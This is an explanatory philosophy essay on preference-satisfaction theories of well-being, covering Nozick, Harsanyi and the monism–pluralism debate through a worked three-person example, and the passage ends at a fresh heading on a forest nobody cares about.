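# Preference-satisfaction theories of value: one simple rule with complex content

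## What preference-satisfaction theories say

Preference-satisfaction theories of value, which philosophers also call desire theories, hold that what is good for someone, or good overall, depends on whether what people want happens. In the simplest version, getting what you want is good for you, not getting it is bad for you, and nothing else is good or bad for you in itself. The theory gained acceptance in the early and middle twentieth century, especially among economists, and it remains one of the leading accounts of what makes a life go well.

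"Good for you" is narrower than "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a Vermeer. The painting's serenity may be a good thing about it, and looking at it may be good for you, but nothing is good *for* a painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, whether or not it is good for the giver. Well-being is the "good for" kind of value, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. "Good overall" describes a whole outcome, including everyone in it, so a theorist who starts from well-being needs some way of combining the well-being of different people to judge it.

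The other phrase, "in itself", separates what is good from what is merely useful. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows, so she gets what she wanted but it does her no good. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood notes that even this modest restriction has a drawback, since a father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card plausibly benefits when they arrive, although he may want them only as a means.

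Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people in their own right. They usually add that these things are good even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them. The three views agree in ordinary cases, because most people want friends and enjoy having them. They disagree when someone has no interest in friends, or when the pleasure depends on a mistaken belief.

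### Wanting, getting and feeling satisfied

In this literature, a desire is an attitude to a state of affairs, or a way the world might be. Someone who wants a garden wants it to be the case that she has one. The desire is satisfied if that state of affairs comes about and frustrated if it does not. "Satisfied" is used here roughly as it is when a number satisfies an equation. On standard forms of the theory, the person need not feel satisfied or even find out that she got what she wanted.

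The usual reason for defining satisfaction without reference to feelings comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences in advance, from a large library if your own imagination runs short, and once inside you don't know you are there. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life. He argued that we want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, many of us want contact with a reality that other people did not build.

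If only the feel of a life mattered, it would be hard to say what the tank lacks. A desire theorist can say it easily. A novelist wants to write a novel, the novel does not exist, and her desire is frustrated however triumphant she feels. (Someone who really wanted nothing except certain experiences would get everything she wanted in the tank, and the desire theorist has to accept that plugging in would suit her.)

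The case does not establish the desire theory, and Nozick did not claim that it did. In the 1989 part of the text, he denied that "getting whatever you desire" is the standard. He wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. An objective list theorist can say the same. Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so a habit of valuing real activities for themselves may be justified by the pleasure it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the machine, which seems right, but the example does show clearly where hedonism and the desire theory disagree.

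The positive case for the desire theory rests mostly on an idea Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton. It is hard to believe that we can benefit a person by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Whatever is good for her must appeal to her, or at least would if she were rational and aware, and wanting something is the most obvious way of finding it appealing.

Separating satisfaction from feeling also creates a problem. Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never seeing him again. Later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger is cured. The unrestricted theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for states of affairs that require the person's own existence. This excludes Parfit's desire for the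 stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a devoted fan's desire that her team win. Heathwood has suggested counting only satisfactions that the person is aware of, though he concedes the awkward result that a spouse's affair doesn't harm you if you never learn of it. Some desire theorists instead accept that the cure was good for Parfit, and the simplest theory includes neither restriction.

### The formula, and where it came from

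Strength matters: most desire theorists agree that the more strongly you want something, the better it is for you to get it and the worse to miss it. (They agree less about whether it matters how long you have wanted it.) The simplest theory can then be a piece of arithmetic:

welfare of a person = total strength of their satisfied desires − total strength of their frustrated desires

On a rival version, the best life for a person is the one they would most want to lead as a whole, rather than the one with the largest sum of satisfied preferences. The two versions can rank lives differently, because people sometimes prefer a life with less total satisfaction.

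Plato gave an early version of the idea behind the formula to Callicles, a character whom Socrates sets out to refute, but the modern theory grew out of economics. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons still understood utility as a measure of happiness. A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, agreed that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly, using money to gauge people's desires. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept only the desires. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, dates the change to Vilfredo Pareto and especially to John Hicks in 1939, after whom a utility function became only a convenient mathematical summary of a person's preferences. He says the change appealed to economists because it let them drop an outdated psychology in which people pursue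 only pleasure, and because they could observe choices but not happiness.

The economist John Harsanyi turned this practice into an ethical principle, which he called preference autonomy. In a 1977 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He qualified this rule by correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning, and by excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice entirely when adding up the good of society.

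Preference utilitarianism, the moral theory he built on the principle, extends the formula from one person to everybody. Work out each person's welfare, add the results, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total. (Harsanyi himself used the average. With a fixed number of people the average and the total rank outcomes in the same order, and they diverge only when the size of the population is at stake.)

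### Ana, Bo and Chandra

Suppose there are only three people. Ana wants to finish a symphony (strength 6) and to hear the truth about it (4). Bo wants his children to flourish (8) and wants quiet mornings (2). Chandra wants to prove a theorem (5) and to see a wetland preserved (5). They want each of these things for its own sake.

The year could go in one of two ways. In the busy year, builders drain the wetland and start work at dawn under Bo's window. His children still do well, Chandra proves her theorem, and Ana finishes her symphony, which her friends applaud but privately think is dull. In the quiet year, nobody builds anything. Bo's children are happy and his mornings are undisturbed. Chandra spends so long defending the wetland that she doesn't prove her theorem, and Ana abandons her symphony after a candid friend tells her it is dull.

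| | Busy year | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Bo | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Chandra | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Ana's entry for the busy year would be the same even if she never suspected her friends. She would feel that she had everything, but according to the theory she would have 2 out of 10.

The totals are equal, so a preference utilitarian judges the two years equally good, although Ana does worse in the quiet one and Bo does better. Sen and Williams object that once the utilitarian has recorded each person's utility and added it in, persons count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. Harsanyi had an argument for adding. Applied here, it involves someone choosing between the two years with an equal chance of being Ana, Bo or Chandra. Harsanyi held that a rational chooser maximises expected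 utility, which is 8 ÷ 3 in both years, and so has no reason to favour either. John Rawls started from almost the same imagined choice but told the chooser to look only at the worst position. That rule, which Harsanyi thought highly irrational, favours the busy year, where nobody falls below 0. The dispute is about how to combine people's welfare, so it would arise for hedonists too.

All of this assumes that the strengths of preferences are comparable across people, so that Ana's 6 is more than Chandra's 5. Many philosophers and economists have doubted this. Harsanyi defended it by arguing that we constantly make such comparisons, as when a family has to decide who most needs the last of the food. We make them, he said, by imagining ourselves in another person's place with that person's tastes and upbringing. This method depends on the postulate that people's basic reactions are much alike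 once we allow for such differences. He admitted that no observation could test the postulate, but added that we also rely on it when we take other people to be conscious.

### A long list of things people value

The complexity thesis, a claim from writing on artificial intelligence, seems to conflict with any theory this short. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states it as the claim that what human beings care about cannot be summed up in a few simple rules or compressed into anything shorter, where "complexity" is a technical term related to the length of a description. The standard illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* ranks among the most comprehensive proposed. It includes life and health, pleasure and happiness, knowledge and wisdom,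 beauty, virtue, love and friendship, justice in the distribution of goods and evils, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from a site that explained the problems of making AI safe, argues that attempts to shorten the list by treating some items as means to others usually fail. For example, freedom can look like a means to happiness because giving people slightly more of it may make them slightly happier. But a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find far more efficient means, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no use for freedom. The article restricts the thesis to goals that someone writes out in full beforehand, without letting the machine look at people to find out what they want.

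The three people's wants already span much of Frankena's list. The symphony falls under achievement and self-expression, the honest verdict under truth, the theorem under knowledge, the mornings under peace, and Bo's hopes for his children under love. Chandra's wetland fits less easily. It may be beautiful, but she might want even the parts nobody will ever see preserved, and the formula counts that want at full strength whether or not it fits a heading on Frankena's list. In 1992, Harsanyi listed desires that he thought nearly everyone shares, including desires for comfort and security, health, freedom, suitable work, love and friendship, children, understanding, beauty, accomplishment, and conduct that matches one's moral values. He explained that all these things are valuable to us because they are the objects of our basic desires.

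The theory can be stated in one sentence, but the things it counts as good are as varied as those on Frankena's list of intrinsic goods. Is it a simple theory of value?

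## Does the theory recognise one good or many?

A theory of value can be simple by recognising only one good. Philosophers call such theories monist and theories with several goods pluralist. The dispute about what is good is at least as old as Plato's *Philebus*, in which one side holds that the good is pleasure and the other that it is thought, intelligence and memory. Both sides are monists, as Heathwood points out in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015). Someone who counted both pleasure and knowledge as goods would be a pluralist.

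Only basic goods count for this purpose. A basic good is good in itself, and its goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. This excludes things that are merely useful, and it also excludes a whole life. Bo's life may be good for him in itself, but it is good because of the good things in it, so counting the life as well would count those things twice.

Heathwood counts the desire theory as monist, like hedonism. This is the usual classification, but it needs some defence because the things people want can have little in common. Ana, Bo and Chandra want six things between them, including a finished symphony and an undrained wetland.

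### Counting the things that are good

The obvious test is to count the kinds of thing that are good according to the theory. For the three people, the count could be six, one for each thing they want, or one, since each of the six would satisfy a desire if it came about. Desire theorists disagree about where the value lies. The philosopher Pallies distinguishes the "combo view", on which the good thing is the combination of wanting something and having it, from the "object view", on which it is only the thing wanted.

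The test would fail even if they agreed, because it is too easy to invent kinds. The pleasures of food, art and thought are different kinds of thing, so by this test hedonists, who are supposed to be the clearest monists, recognise at least three goods. Someone who thinks that pleasure and knowledge are both basic goods seems to be a pluralist, but Heathwood points out that *being an instance of either pleasure or knowledge* is also a kind. The pleasure of a morning coffee and whatever you learn from the newspaper both belong to it, which leaves one good. The same trick would reduce Frankena's whole list to a single item.

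The desire theory faces two problems if it claims to recognise only one good. Satisfied desires come in kinds, just as pleasures do, and a pluralist might suspect that "what people want", like "pleasure or knowledge", is one label for unrelated things. Elinor Mason raises the second worry more generally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). We use "well-being" as if it named one thing, but it may be shorthand for a group that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Someone who says that well-being is the only value may therefore be a monist in name only. Mason adds that a monist has to defend the claim that the one value really is one.

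"Satisfaction" is a better candidate for a single good than "well-being". All satisfied desires have something in common that you can state without listing what people desire: someone wants a state of affairs, and it comes about. By contrast, the only way to describe what unites "pleasure or knowledge" is to name both. The word "want" needs more care, though. *Classifying theories of welfare* (Woodard 2012) distinguishes desiring something from liking it, and cites the philosopher Roger Crisp's example of an ascetic who enjoys being near someone attractive but strongly wishes that the enjoyment would stop. A theorist who used "desire" for both attitudes might well be treating two goods as one.

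### Which things are good, and why

Crisp also drew a distinction on which much of the later discussion relies. An enumerative theory lists the things that are good for people, and an explanatory theory explains why those things are good for them. People can agree about which things are good and disagree about why. Woodard notes that pleasure, for example, could be good for us because it is pleasant, because it satisfies our desires, because it is objectively valuable, or because Dionysus made it so. If people wanted nothing except pleasant experiences, a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree on the entire list of goods and still disagree about why the things on it were good.

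Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that the desire theory is only explanatory. Hedonists and objective list theorists name the things that are good for us, whereas desire theorists say only that something is good for someone on the condition that it fulfils one of her desires. Fletcher thinks they are right not to give a list. A complete one would have to contain everything that anyone desires, and nobody needs it, because the theory already implies that we can find out what is good for a person by finding out what she wants. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the divine-command theory, which explains what makes actions wrong. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask how many goods a desire theorist recognises.

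A desire theorist could reply that the good things are all and only the things a person desires. Fletcher considers this version and calls it a "spare wheel", because anyone who accepts the explanation learns nothing new from it. It becomes informative only with a further claim about what the person wants. If we hear that a man wants nothing but knowledge, we can conclude that only knowledge is good for him, but all the new information comes from the claim about his desires. Similarly, nobody could work out from the formula that a wetland matters to Chandra's welfare without asking her what she wants.

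Woodard is not convinced. "Whatever Smith desires" seems to him an economical way to enumerate the things that Smith desires, though he admits that it isn't very informative. It is also compatible with a different explanation of why those things are good for her. Perhaps getting what she wants is good for Smith because having and satisfying desires fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent, and fulfilling that nature is objectively valuable. On that view, the desire theory identifies which things are good for Smith, and something else explains why they are good for her. Eden Lin goes further and argues that hedonism, objective list theories and the desire theory are all both enumerative and explanatory. He published the argument in 2017 and summarises it in *Philosopher Spotlight* (Lin 2021).

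Fletcher's own argument gives some support to Lin. Fletcher says that the enumerative claim adds nothing because it already follows from the explanatory one. But if it follows, anyone who accepts the explanatory claim is also committed to the enumerative one, which an objective list theorist would reject. It implies that a piece of knowledge Bo doesn't want, and never will, is of no benefit to him in itself. Fletcher's argument does show that the list gives very little detail until we know what people want.

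Crisp remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a theorist can state what is in effect one theory in two ways. The theorist can say that various things are good because they satisfy desires, or that the good thing is the satisfaction of desire. Crisp sees no harm in this as long as the theorist makes clear which things are good and what makes them good. In our example, the first version lists six good things and the second lists one. If they are the same theory, the number of things listed cannot determine whether it is monist.

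### Counting explanations

Heathwood answers this question by counting good-makers, the features that explain why good things are good. A theory is monist if one feature explains the goodness of everything that is good in itself, and pluralist if the explanation differs among those things.

This deals with both awkward cases. For a hedonist, the pleasure of drinking coffee is good because it is a pleasure. It is also a gustatory pleasure, but that doesn't help to explain its value. The pleasure of finishing a logic proof is good for the same reason, so hedonism is monist after all. For someone who values both pleasure and knowledge, the coffee was good because it was a pleasure, and what they learned from the newspaper was good because it was knowledge. It would be odd to say that the coffee was good because it was either a pleasure or a piece of knowledge. This theory gives two explanations,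 so it is pluralist even if someone describes its contents as a single good, "pleasure or knowledge".

A long list of goods does not make a theory pluralist, either. Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing the excellences of human nature, and a perfectionist might name dozens of them. Heathwood still classes the theory as monist, because each excellence is good for the same reason, that it is a human perfection. In a pluralist theory, each basic good is typically its own good-maker, so health, for example, might be good simply because it is health.

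Lin (2015), in *Monism and pluralism*, defines the views in much the same way. A monist holds that whenever two particular things are basically good for you, their goodness has the same explanation, and a pluralist denies this. A theory is therefore pluralist if it gives different explanations for even one pair of such goods.

Chandra's two wants make a suitable pair. Suppose that, in some luckier year, she proves her theorem and the wetland survives. According to the desire theorist, the theorem is good for her because she wanted to prove it and did, and the preservation of the wetland is good for her because she wanted that and it happened. That one of these concerns mathematics and the other concerns mud and reeds is like the coffee's being on a Tuesday. An objective list theorist would probably say that the theorem is good for her as an achievement or as knowledge, and might deny that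 the wetland does her any good at all. Ana's symphony and Bo's quiet mornings give the same result. The desires differ in strength, but strength bears on how good it is to get something, and the reason why it is good stays the same. (Heathwood treats John Stuart Mill similarly. Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect more valuable than equally intense pleasures of sensation, but he presumably still counts as a monist, since what makes either kind good is that it is a pleasure.)

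The desire theory is therefore monist by this test if the explanation stops at the desire. Crisp doubts that it does. He follows Aristotle in holding that we want things such as writing a great novel because we already think them good, not that we think them good because they will satisfy our desire. If he is right, it is natural to explain why the theorem and the wetland are good for Chandra by what she saw in each, which was probably different. The desire theorist can accept that Chandra has different reasons for wanting each, but must deny that those reasons make the theorem and the wetland good for her. The theory's monism depends on that denial, which is a substantial claim about value.

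### Asking why these goods and not others

Suppose a pluralist proposes that the basic goods are accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. (This is roughly the list of James Griffin, who approached well-being through informed desire.) If she can't explain why virtue and self-respect are missing, the list looks arbitrary. If she can, her explanation will presumably be a criterion for inclusion, a feature that all five goods share and that makes them good. But then there is a single good-maker, so by this test she is, oddly, a monist.

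Harsanyi explained the value of everything on his 1992 list by our basic desires, so he is no more a pluralist than the perfectionist is. Massimo Reichlin defends objective lists differently, with an explanatory account centred on desirability. This raises the question of whether his account leaves more than one good-maker.

Heathwood thinks the argument counts in favour of monism, at least if it is reasonable to demand an explanation. But a pluralist can likewise ask the monist why the satisfaction of desire should be the one thing that makes anything good, and a desire theorist may have no deeper principle to offer. Heathwood concludes that if the demand is equally fair to both sides and neither can meet it, the argument fails. The desire theorist can explain why the theorem and the wetland are both on Chandra's list, which an objective list theorist may find hard, but is no better able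 to explain the first principle itself.

### Plural at the level of choice

Mason distinguishes two kinds of pluralism, which helps classify theories with a single principle and varied results. Foundational pluralism is the view that there are several values at the most basic level, with no one value that includes the rest. Non-foundational pluralism is the view that we face several values when we choose, but can understand them through one more fundamental value. This weaker view is not very controversial, because almost everybody accepts that many different things bear value.

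Mason's example is a passage in which Mill says that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers. On one reading, these experienced judges only help us find out which pleasures are better, and there are at least two ultimate goods, higher and lower pleasures. On the other reading, Mill is a preference utilitarian, and the judges' preferences determine what is valuable. There is then one property of value, being preferred by the judges. The preferences could be the same on both readings, so the number of goods depends on whether the preferences are evidence of value or the source of it.

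The desire theory described so far combines foundational monism with non-foundational pluralism. When Chandra decides whether to spend her year working on a theorem or a wetland, she doesn't need to think about satisfaction itself.

Some pluralists think that satisfaction can't be the only good, because we can reasonably regret what we gave up even when we chose the better option. Heathwood discusses an example from Michael Stocker, in which you have to choose between the pleasure of lying on a beach and the understanding you would gain from discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would give you the better day, you might still feel that you had missed something by choosing it. Nobody who has chosen a large chocolate milkshake feels that way about the medium one. If satisfaction were the only good at stake, these pluralists say, giving up the philosophy for the beach should be like giving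 up the medium milkshake for the large one.

It isn't clear that regret favours pluralism, though. Heathwood replies that we regret missing the valuable thing, and valuable things can differ greatly even if they are all valuable for one reason. A hedonist can say this about the pleasures of the beach and of philosophy. A desire theorist seems to have an even easier answer. Suppose Chandra cared slightly more about the wetland, so that the quiet year was the better one for her. Her desire to prove the theorem would still be frustrated in that year, and the formula subtracts that desire's full strength whatever else she gets. By contrast, someone who buys the large milkshake has usually not frustrated a separate desire for the medium one.

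A desire theorist could adopt a more radical kind of pluralism. Mason reports Amartya Sen's suggestion that different desires might have different sorts of value, as different pleasures might. Heathwood describes a hedonist version, in which only pleasure makes a life better, but the pleasures of smoking a cigar improve it in one way and those of hearing a symphony in another. On the desire version, satisfying her desires would still be the only thing that makes Chandra's life better, but the different values would no longer be added together. Her busy year could contain some amount of theorem-value and lack some amount of wetland-value, and there might be no fact about whether the two cancel out. Preference utilitarians need the two to be comparable because they want a total.

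### The objection from a very long list

Defenders of objective lists sometimes complain that monists oversimplify life. A desire theorist might reply that objective list theorists are the ones who oversimplify. Fletcher's list has six items (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue), while a desire theory amounts to a list that might run to millions, one for everything that anyone wants. The usual answer is that preferences can be about any number of things, but the desire theorist values only the satisfaction of those preferences. Nothing similarly unifies a list of six basic goods. Such a list can also include desire satisfaction as an item, and so cover everything that people want as well as its other goods.

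The objection seems right that many different things count as good on this theory. It is less convincing as an argument that the theory is pluralist, because the list of goods changes with a person's desires while the theory stays the same. If Chandra lost all interest in the wetland, its preservation would stop being good for her, and if she took up the cello, her list would gain a new item. A desire theorist would not have to revise anything in either case, whereas an objective list theorist who adds or removes an item has changed her mind about what is valuable. The lists also vary between people, and some creatures will have short ones. Frugé observes in *Structuring Wellbeing* that a cat can value having its hunger sated but cannot value free jazz.

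The reply also has a weak point, because a person who holds the object view thinks that the theorem is valuable for Chandra because Chandra wants it, not that satisfaction is what is valuable. Frugé offers a way to state views of this kind. He separates the grounds of value, which produce it, from the connections, which make those grounds produce it. If a law bans buildings of more than five storeys, the height of a seven-storey building is the ground of its illegality, and the law makes the connection. In Frugé's own theory, knowledge itself is good for someone who values knowledge, and friendship itself is good for someone who values friendship. The grounds are many, but the connection is always the same attitude of valuing, so he calls his theory pluralist about grounds and monist about connections.

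He classes the standard desire theory as monist about grounds because he takes it to locate value in satisfied desires. But a desire theorist who accepted the object view could describe her position in his terms, replacing valuing with wanting. She would then have many grounds, as the person who spoke of a very long list claimed, but still only one connection. Whether to call her a monist depends on whether we count the desire as part of what makes the theorem good, or as the fact that allows the theorem to make itself good. Heathwood's test does not settle this by itself, because it was built for theories with only one "why" to ask.

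### A desire theory with two goods

Some desire-based theories are pluralist by any of these tests. Lin (2016) introduced one named disjunctive desire satisfactionism. He calls it a subjective list theory, meaning that there is more than one basic good and each involves the person's favourable attitudes, as in other desire theories.

Lin compares it with two monist rivals: the standard desire theory and subjective desire satisfactionism, which requires only that the person believe she has what she wants. In the busy year, when Ana wrongly believes her friends' praise is honest, she gets only 2 on the standard theory. She gets 6 + 4 = 10 on the subjective theory, the same as if the praise had been honest, so this theory faces the experience machine objection, which the standard theory avoids.

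Lin argues that the standard theory has its own trouble with attitudinal pleasure, the pleasure of being pleased about something. Ana spends an evening delighted at what she takes to be honest praise. Other things being equal, her life seems to go better for her that evening than if she had felt nothing, yet her desire for the truth is frustrated throughout. A desire theorist could answer that she presumably also wants to be enjoying herself. But Lin claims welfare is higher *whenever* someone feels such a pleasure, so the theorist would need to find a satisfied desire of the right kind in every case.

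Lin's disjunctive theory counts either sort of satisfaction. The symphony is good for Ana because she wanted to finish it and did, and the evening is good for her because she believes she has what she wants. These are different explanations, so the theory is pluralist by Lin's own definition. A monist could try to merge the two sorts of satisfaction into one good, "satisfaction in fact or in belief", but this looks like "pleasure or knowledge" again. Mason says that a disjunction is a giveaway that someone is presenting two principles as one.

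Lin's earlier paper, *Pluralism About Well-Being* (2014), argued for pluralism more generally, also from the timing of pleasure. If a pleasure benefits you at exactly the times when you feel it, Lin reasoned, there must be a basic good that can benefit you only at such times. He argued that there must also be another basic good that is not tied to pleasure in this way. Lin is not a desire theorist. He rejects all theories based wholly on attitudes because of what they imply about newborn infants, and he expects the true theory to be an objective list that includes something like desire satisfaction.

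If there are two goods, someone has to decide how much each is worth. In Ana's case, they would have to decide how much of her evening's mistaken happiness would make up for the frustration of her desire for the truth. Fletcher acknowledges a similar gap in his own list, since people who accept all six items can still disagree about their relative importance. The simple formula needs no such weighting, and it applies to symphonies and wetlands alike once we know how strongly people want them.

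The disagreement about number can be merely verbal. Suppose two people agree about which things are good for Chandra, that they are good because she wants them, and how much each is worth. If one says that the theory has a single good and the other says that it has as many goods as there are desires, they are probably using "good" differently, the first to mean satisfaction and the second to mean the things that satisfy her desires. They would disagree about more than words if they disputed whether the wetland's survival is itself valuable for Chandra, or only the fact that she wanted it to survive and it did.

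## Is the good thing the satisfaction or what is wanted?

When Chandra wants a wetland to survive and it does, the good thing could be the wetland's survival or her getting what she wanted. These two answers lead to different lists of what is good, though desire theorists often write as if the choice between them made no difference.

Suppose a person wants a state of affairs *p* for its own sake, and *p* comes about. According to the satisfaction reading of the desire theory (the combo view), the basic good is the combination of her wanting *p* and *p* obtaining. According to the object reading, the basic good is just *p*, and her desire explains why *p* is good for her but is not part of the good thing.

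In a lucky year, all six of the things that Ana, Bo and Chandra want might come about. The basic goods of that year would then be:

| | Satisfaction reading | Object reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She wants to finish a symphony, and she does | She finishes a symphony |
| Ana | She wants to hear the truth about it, and she does | She hears the truth about it |
| Bo | He wants his children to flourish, and they do | His children flourish |
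| Bo | He wants quiet mornings, and he has them | He has quiet mornings |
| Chandra | She wants to prove a theorem, and she does | She proves a theorem |
| Chandra | She wants the wetland to survive, and it does | The wetland survives |

The six entries for the satisfaction reading all have the same form, so they are instances of one kind of good. The entries for the object reading are six different states of affairs, none of which includes a desire.

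The readings can still give the same answer about how well off everyone is. The figures for the busy and quiet years would be the same whether the bad thing for Ana is missing the truth or the combination of wanting the truth and missing it.

This may be why so many statements of the theory are loose. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, summarises it as saying that something is good for me "to the extent that I desire it", which taken literally is the object reading. Harsanyi's remark that things are valuable to us because they are the objects of our basic desires is also the object reading. *Hedonism, Preferentialism, and Value Bearers* says the theory is customarily taken to give value to any object of a final preference, meaning anything that someone prefers for its own sake. Heathwood instead favours the combination.

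### The spectator and the participant

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) contains the first extended discussion of the two readings. It is a dialogue about preference utilitarianism, so it concerns what is good overall rather than what is good for a particular person. Österberg, who seems to have been the first to notice the distinction, defends the satisfaction reading, and Rabinowicz defends the object reading.

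In a short version in Swedish, *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) uses the example of a rain forest that we want to preserve for its own sake. Our desire is satisfied if and only if the forest survives, but this is true only because we happen to have that desire. The forest's survival and the satisfaction of our desire are therefore distinct states of affairs, and we can ask which is valuable. Rabinowicz chooses the forest's survival, though he holds only that if preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all, it is more reasonable in this form.

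The two philosophers connect each reading with a different picture of the ideal utilitarian. A spectator considers everyone's desires from outside. She is impartial and wishes Ana, Bo and Chandra well, but she can wish Chandra well without caring about wetlands. She wants Chandra to get what Chandra wants, which suggests the satisfaction reading. A participant instead imagines herself in each person's position and takes on that person's preferences. When she takes on Chandra's, she sees a wetland worth preserving, which suggests the object reading. Rabinowicz traces the participant to David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, and the spectator, with some simplification, to Immanuel Kant, who denied that the things we happen to want have unconditional value.

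If the participant takes over Ana's desire to finish a symphony, does she become Ana's rival and want to finish one herself? Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, discusses a similar worry, which he takes from Ingmar Persson, about a man who takes over his neighbour's desire for a job. He answers that the neighbour's preference is for a state of affairs in which the neighbour has the job, so anyone who wants the job for himself has not taken over that preference.

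In their review, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubted that the models lead to the readings, neither of which they found plausible. They thought the argument about the spectator was especially weak. A detached spectator sets aside her own interests, but that doesn't settle what she will think a good life consists in. She might well conclude that having certain goods, such as friends, is good for people whether or not they want them. And if stepping back makes the wetland seem unimportant, it isn't clear why Chandra's getting what she wants should still seem important. The reviewers found the step from participation to the object reading more plausible, but sympathising with Chandra might mean only sharing her feelings, not coming to value what she values.

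McNaughton and Garrard suggest a simpler origin for the satisfaction reading. Utilitarians usually hold that only well-being is good overall, and anyone who adds that well-being consists in satisfied preferences arrives at the satisfaction reading without adopting any special standpoint. Van Roojen (1996) gives the same explanation, and suggests that object theorists may instead start from the thought that people are the best judges of what is valuable. Preferences would then be evidence of value, as the preferences of experienced judges are on one interpretation of Mill, and their theory would no longer be a desire theory in the sense used here. These explanations seem better than the models because they identify a belief about value that would support each reading.

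The participant also has trouble adding up preferences. Brännmark imagines a mother with one banknote and no preference between two collecting boxes, one for political prisoners and one for rain forests. Her husband prefers the prisoners, and each of her two children prefers the rain forests. His preference is the strongest of the three, but the children's together outweigh it. A spectator would add up the preferences and give the money to the forests. A participant takes over her husband's preference, then the first child's, and then finds that she already has the second child's. Thinking of the same reason twice doesn't usually make it twice as strong. Brännmark's tentative solution is that she must take over each preference along with the experiences and beliefs behind it, which will differ between the children and so may keep their preferences separate.

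Rabinowicz has a further reason to keep people's preferences separate. Rawls, like Sen and Williams, accused utilitarians of losing sight of individuals, and the participant does seem to merge everyone's desires into one system. Rabinowicz replies that even one person's desires don't simply push against each other like forces. Someone who has to choose between ambition and friendship may have no common measure for them. Different people's preferences could likewise remain distinct in the participant's thinking. But he admits that some of these conflicts may have no resolution, which is a serious problem for a preference utilitarian. The earlier judgement that the busy year and the quiet year were equally good depended on adding up everything Ana, Bo and Chandra wanted.

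### What we care about when we want something

The case for the object reading doesn't depend on the participant. Suppose you want to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity, nobody else is affected, and you would still want this after careful thought. Rabinowicz holds that in such conditions a moral theory should assign value to the goals you actually have. Your goal is to understand relativity, not to understand it *provided that you want to*, and you may not care about the further fact that one of your desires has come true. The satisfaction reading gives value only to that further fact, whereas the object reading gives value to the understanding.

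Rabinowicz adds an argument adapted from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who pointed out that self-love would have no object if people had no particular appetites and passions. Similarly, if our only preference were to have our preferences satisfied, there would be nothing to satisfy. Rabinowicz argues that the satisfaction theorist relies on people's ordinary desires while denying that the things they desire have any value in themselves. He finds it hard to understand why getting what we want should be the only valuable thing if everything we want is worthless, though he could accept it as one value among others.

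A satisfaction theorist has a fairly good answer to the last point. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The wetland and Chandra's desire may each be worth nothing alone, while the two together are good. This shows that the view is consistent, but not why this combination is the valuable one. The theorist can also tell Butler's followers that a theory of what is good need not be a theory of what people should want. If Chandra cared only about satisfaction, and no longer about the wetland and the theorem, she would have less to satisfy, so on this theory she has a reason to go on caring about them.

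Brännmark thinks this leaves the preference utilitarian in an odd position. As a moral agent, she believes only satisfaction is valuable in itself, but in the rest of her life she has to care about music or her children for their own sake. If she cannot keep the two attitudes separate, she may come to treat her ordinary wants as means to satisfaction, which brings back Butler's problem. A satisfaction theorist can accept that this is uncomfortable but deny that it makes the theory false. Hedonists face the same difficulty and answer it in the same way.

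The most direct objection to the object reading is that if the rain forest is valuable in itself, its value should depend on what the forest is like, and being wanted by us is not part of what it is like. Rabinowicz replies that we should distinguish the features we value a thing for from whatever gives rise to its value. In chess, a move is legal because of features of the move and the position on the board, but a social convention gives those features their significance. Similarly, we value the forest for its own features, and our preferences make those features matter. Frugé's example of the law about tall buildings has the same structure.

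### A forest that nobody cares about

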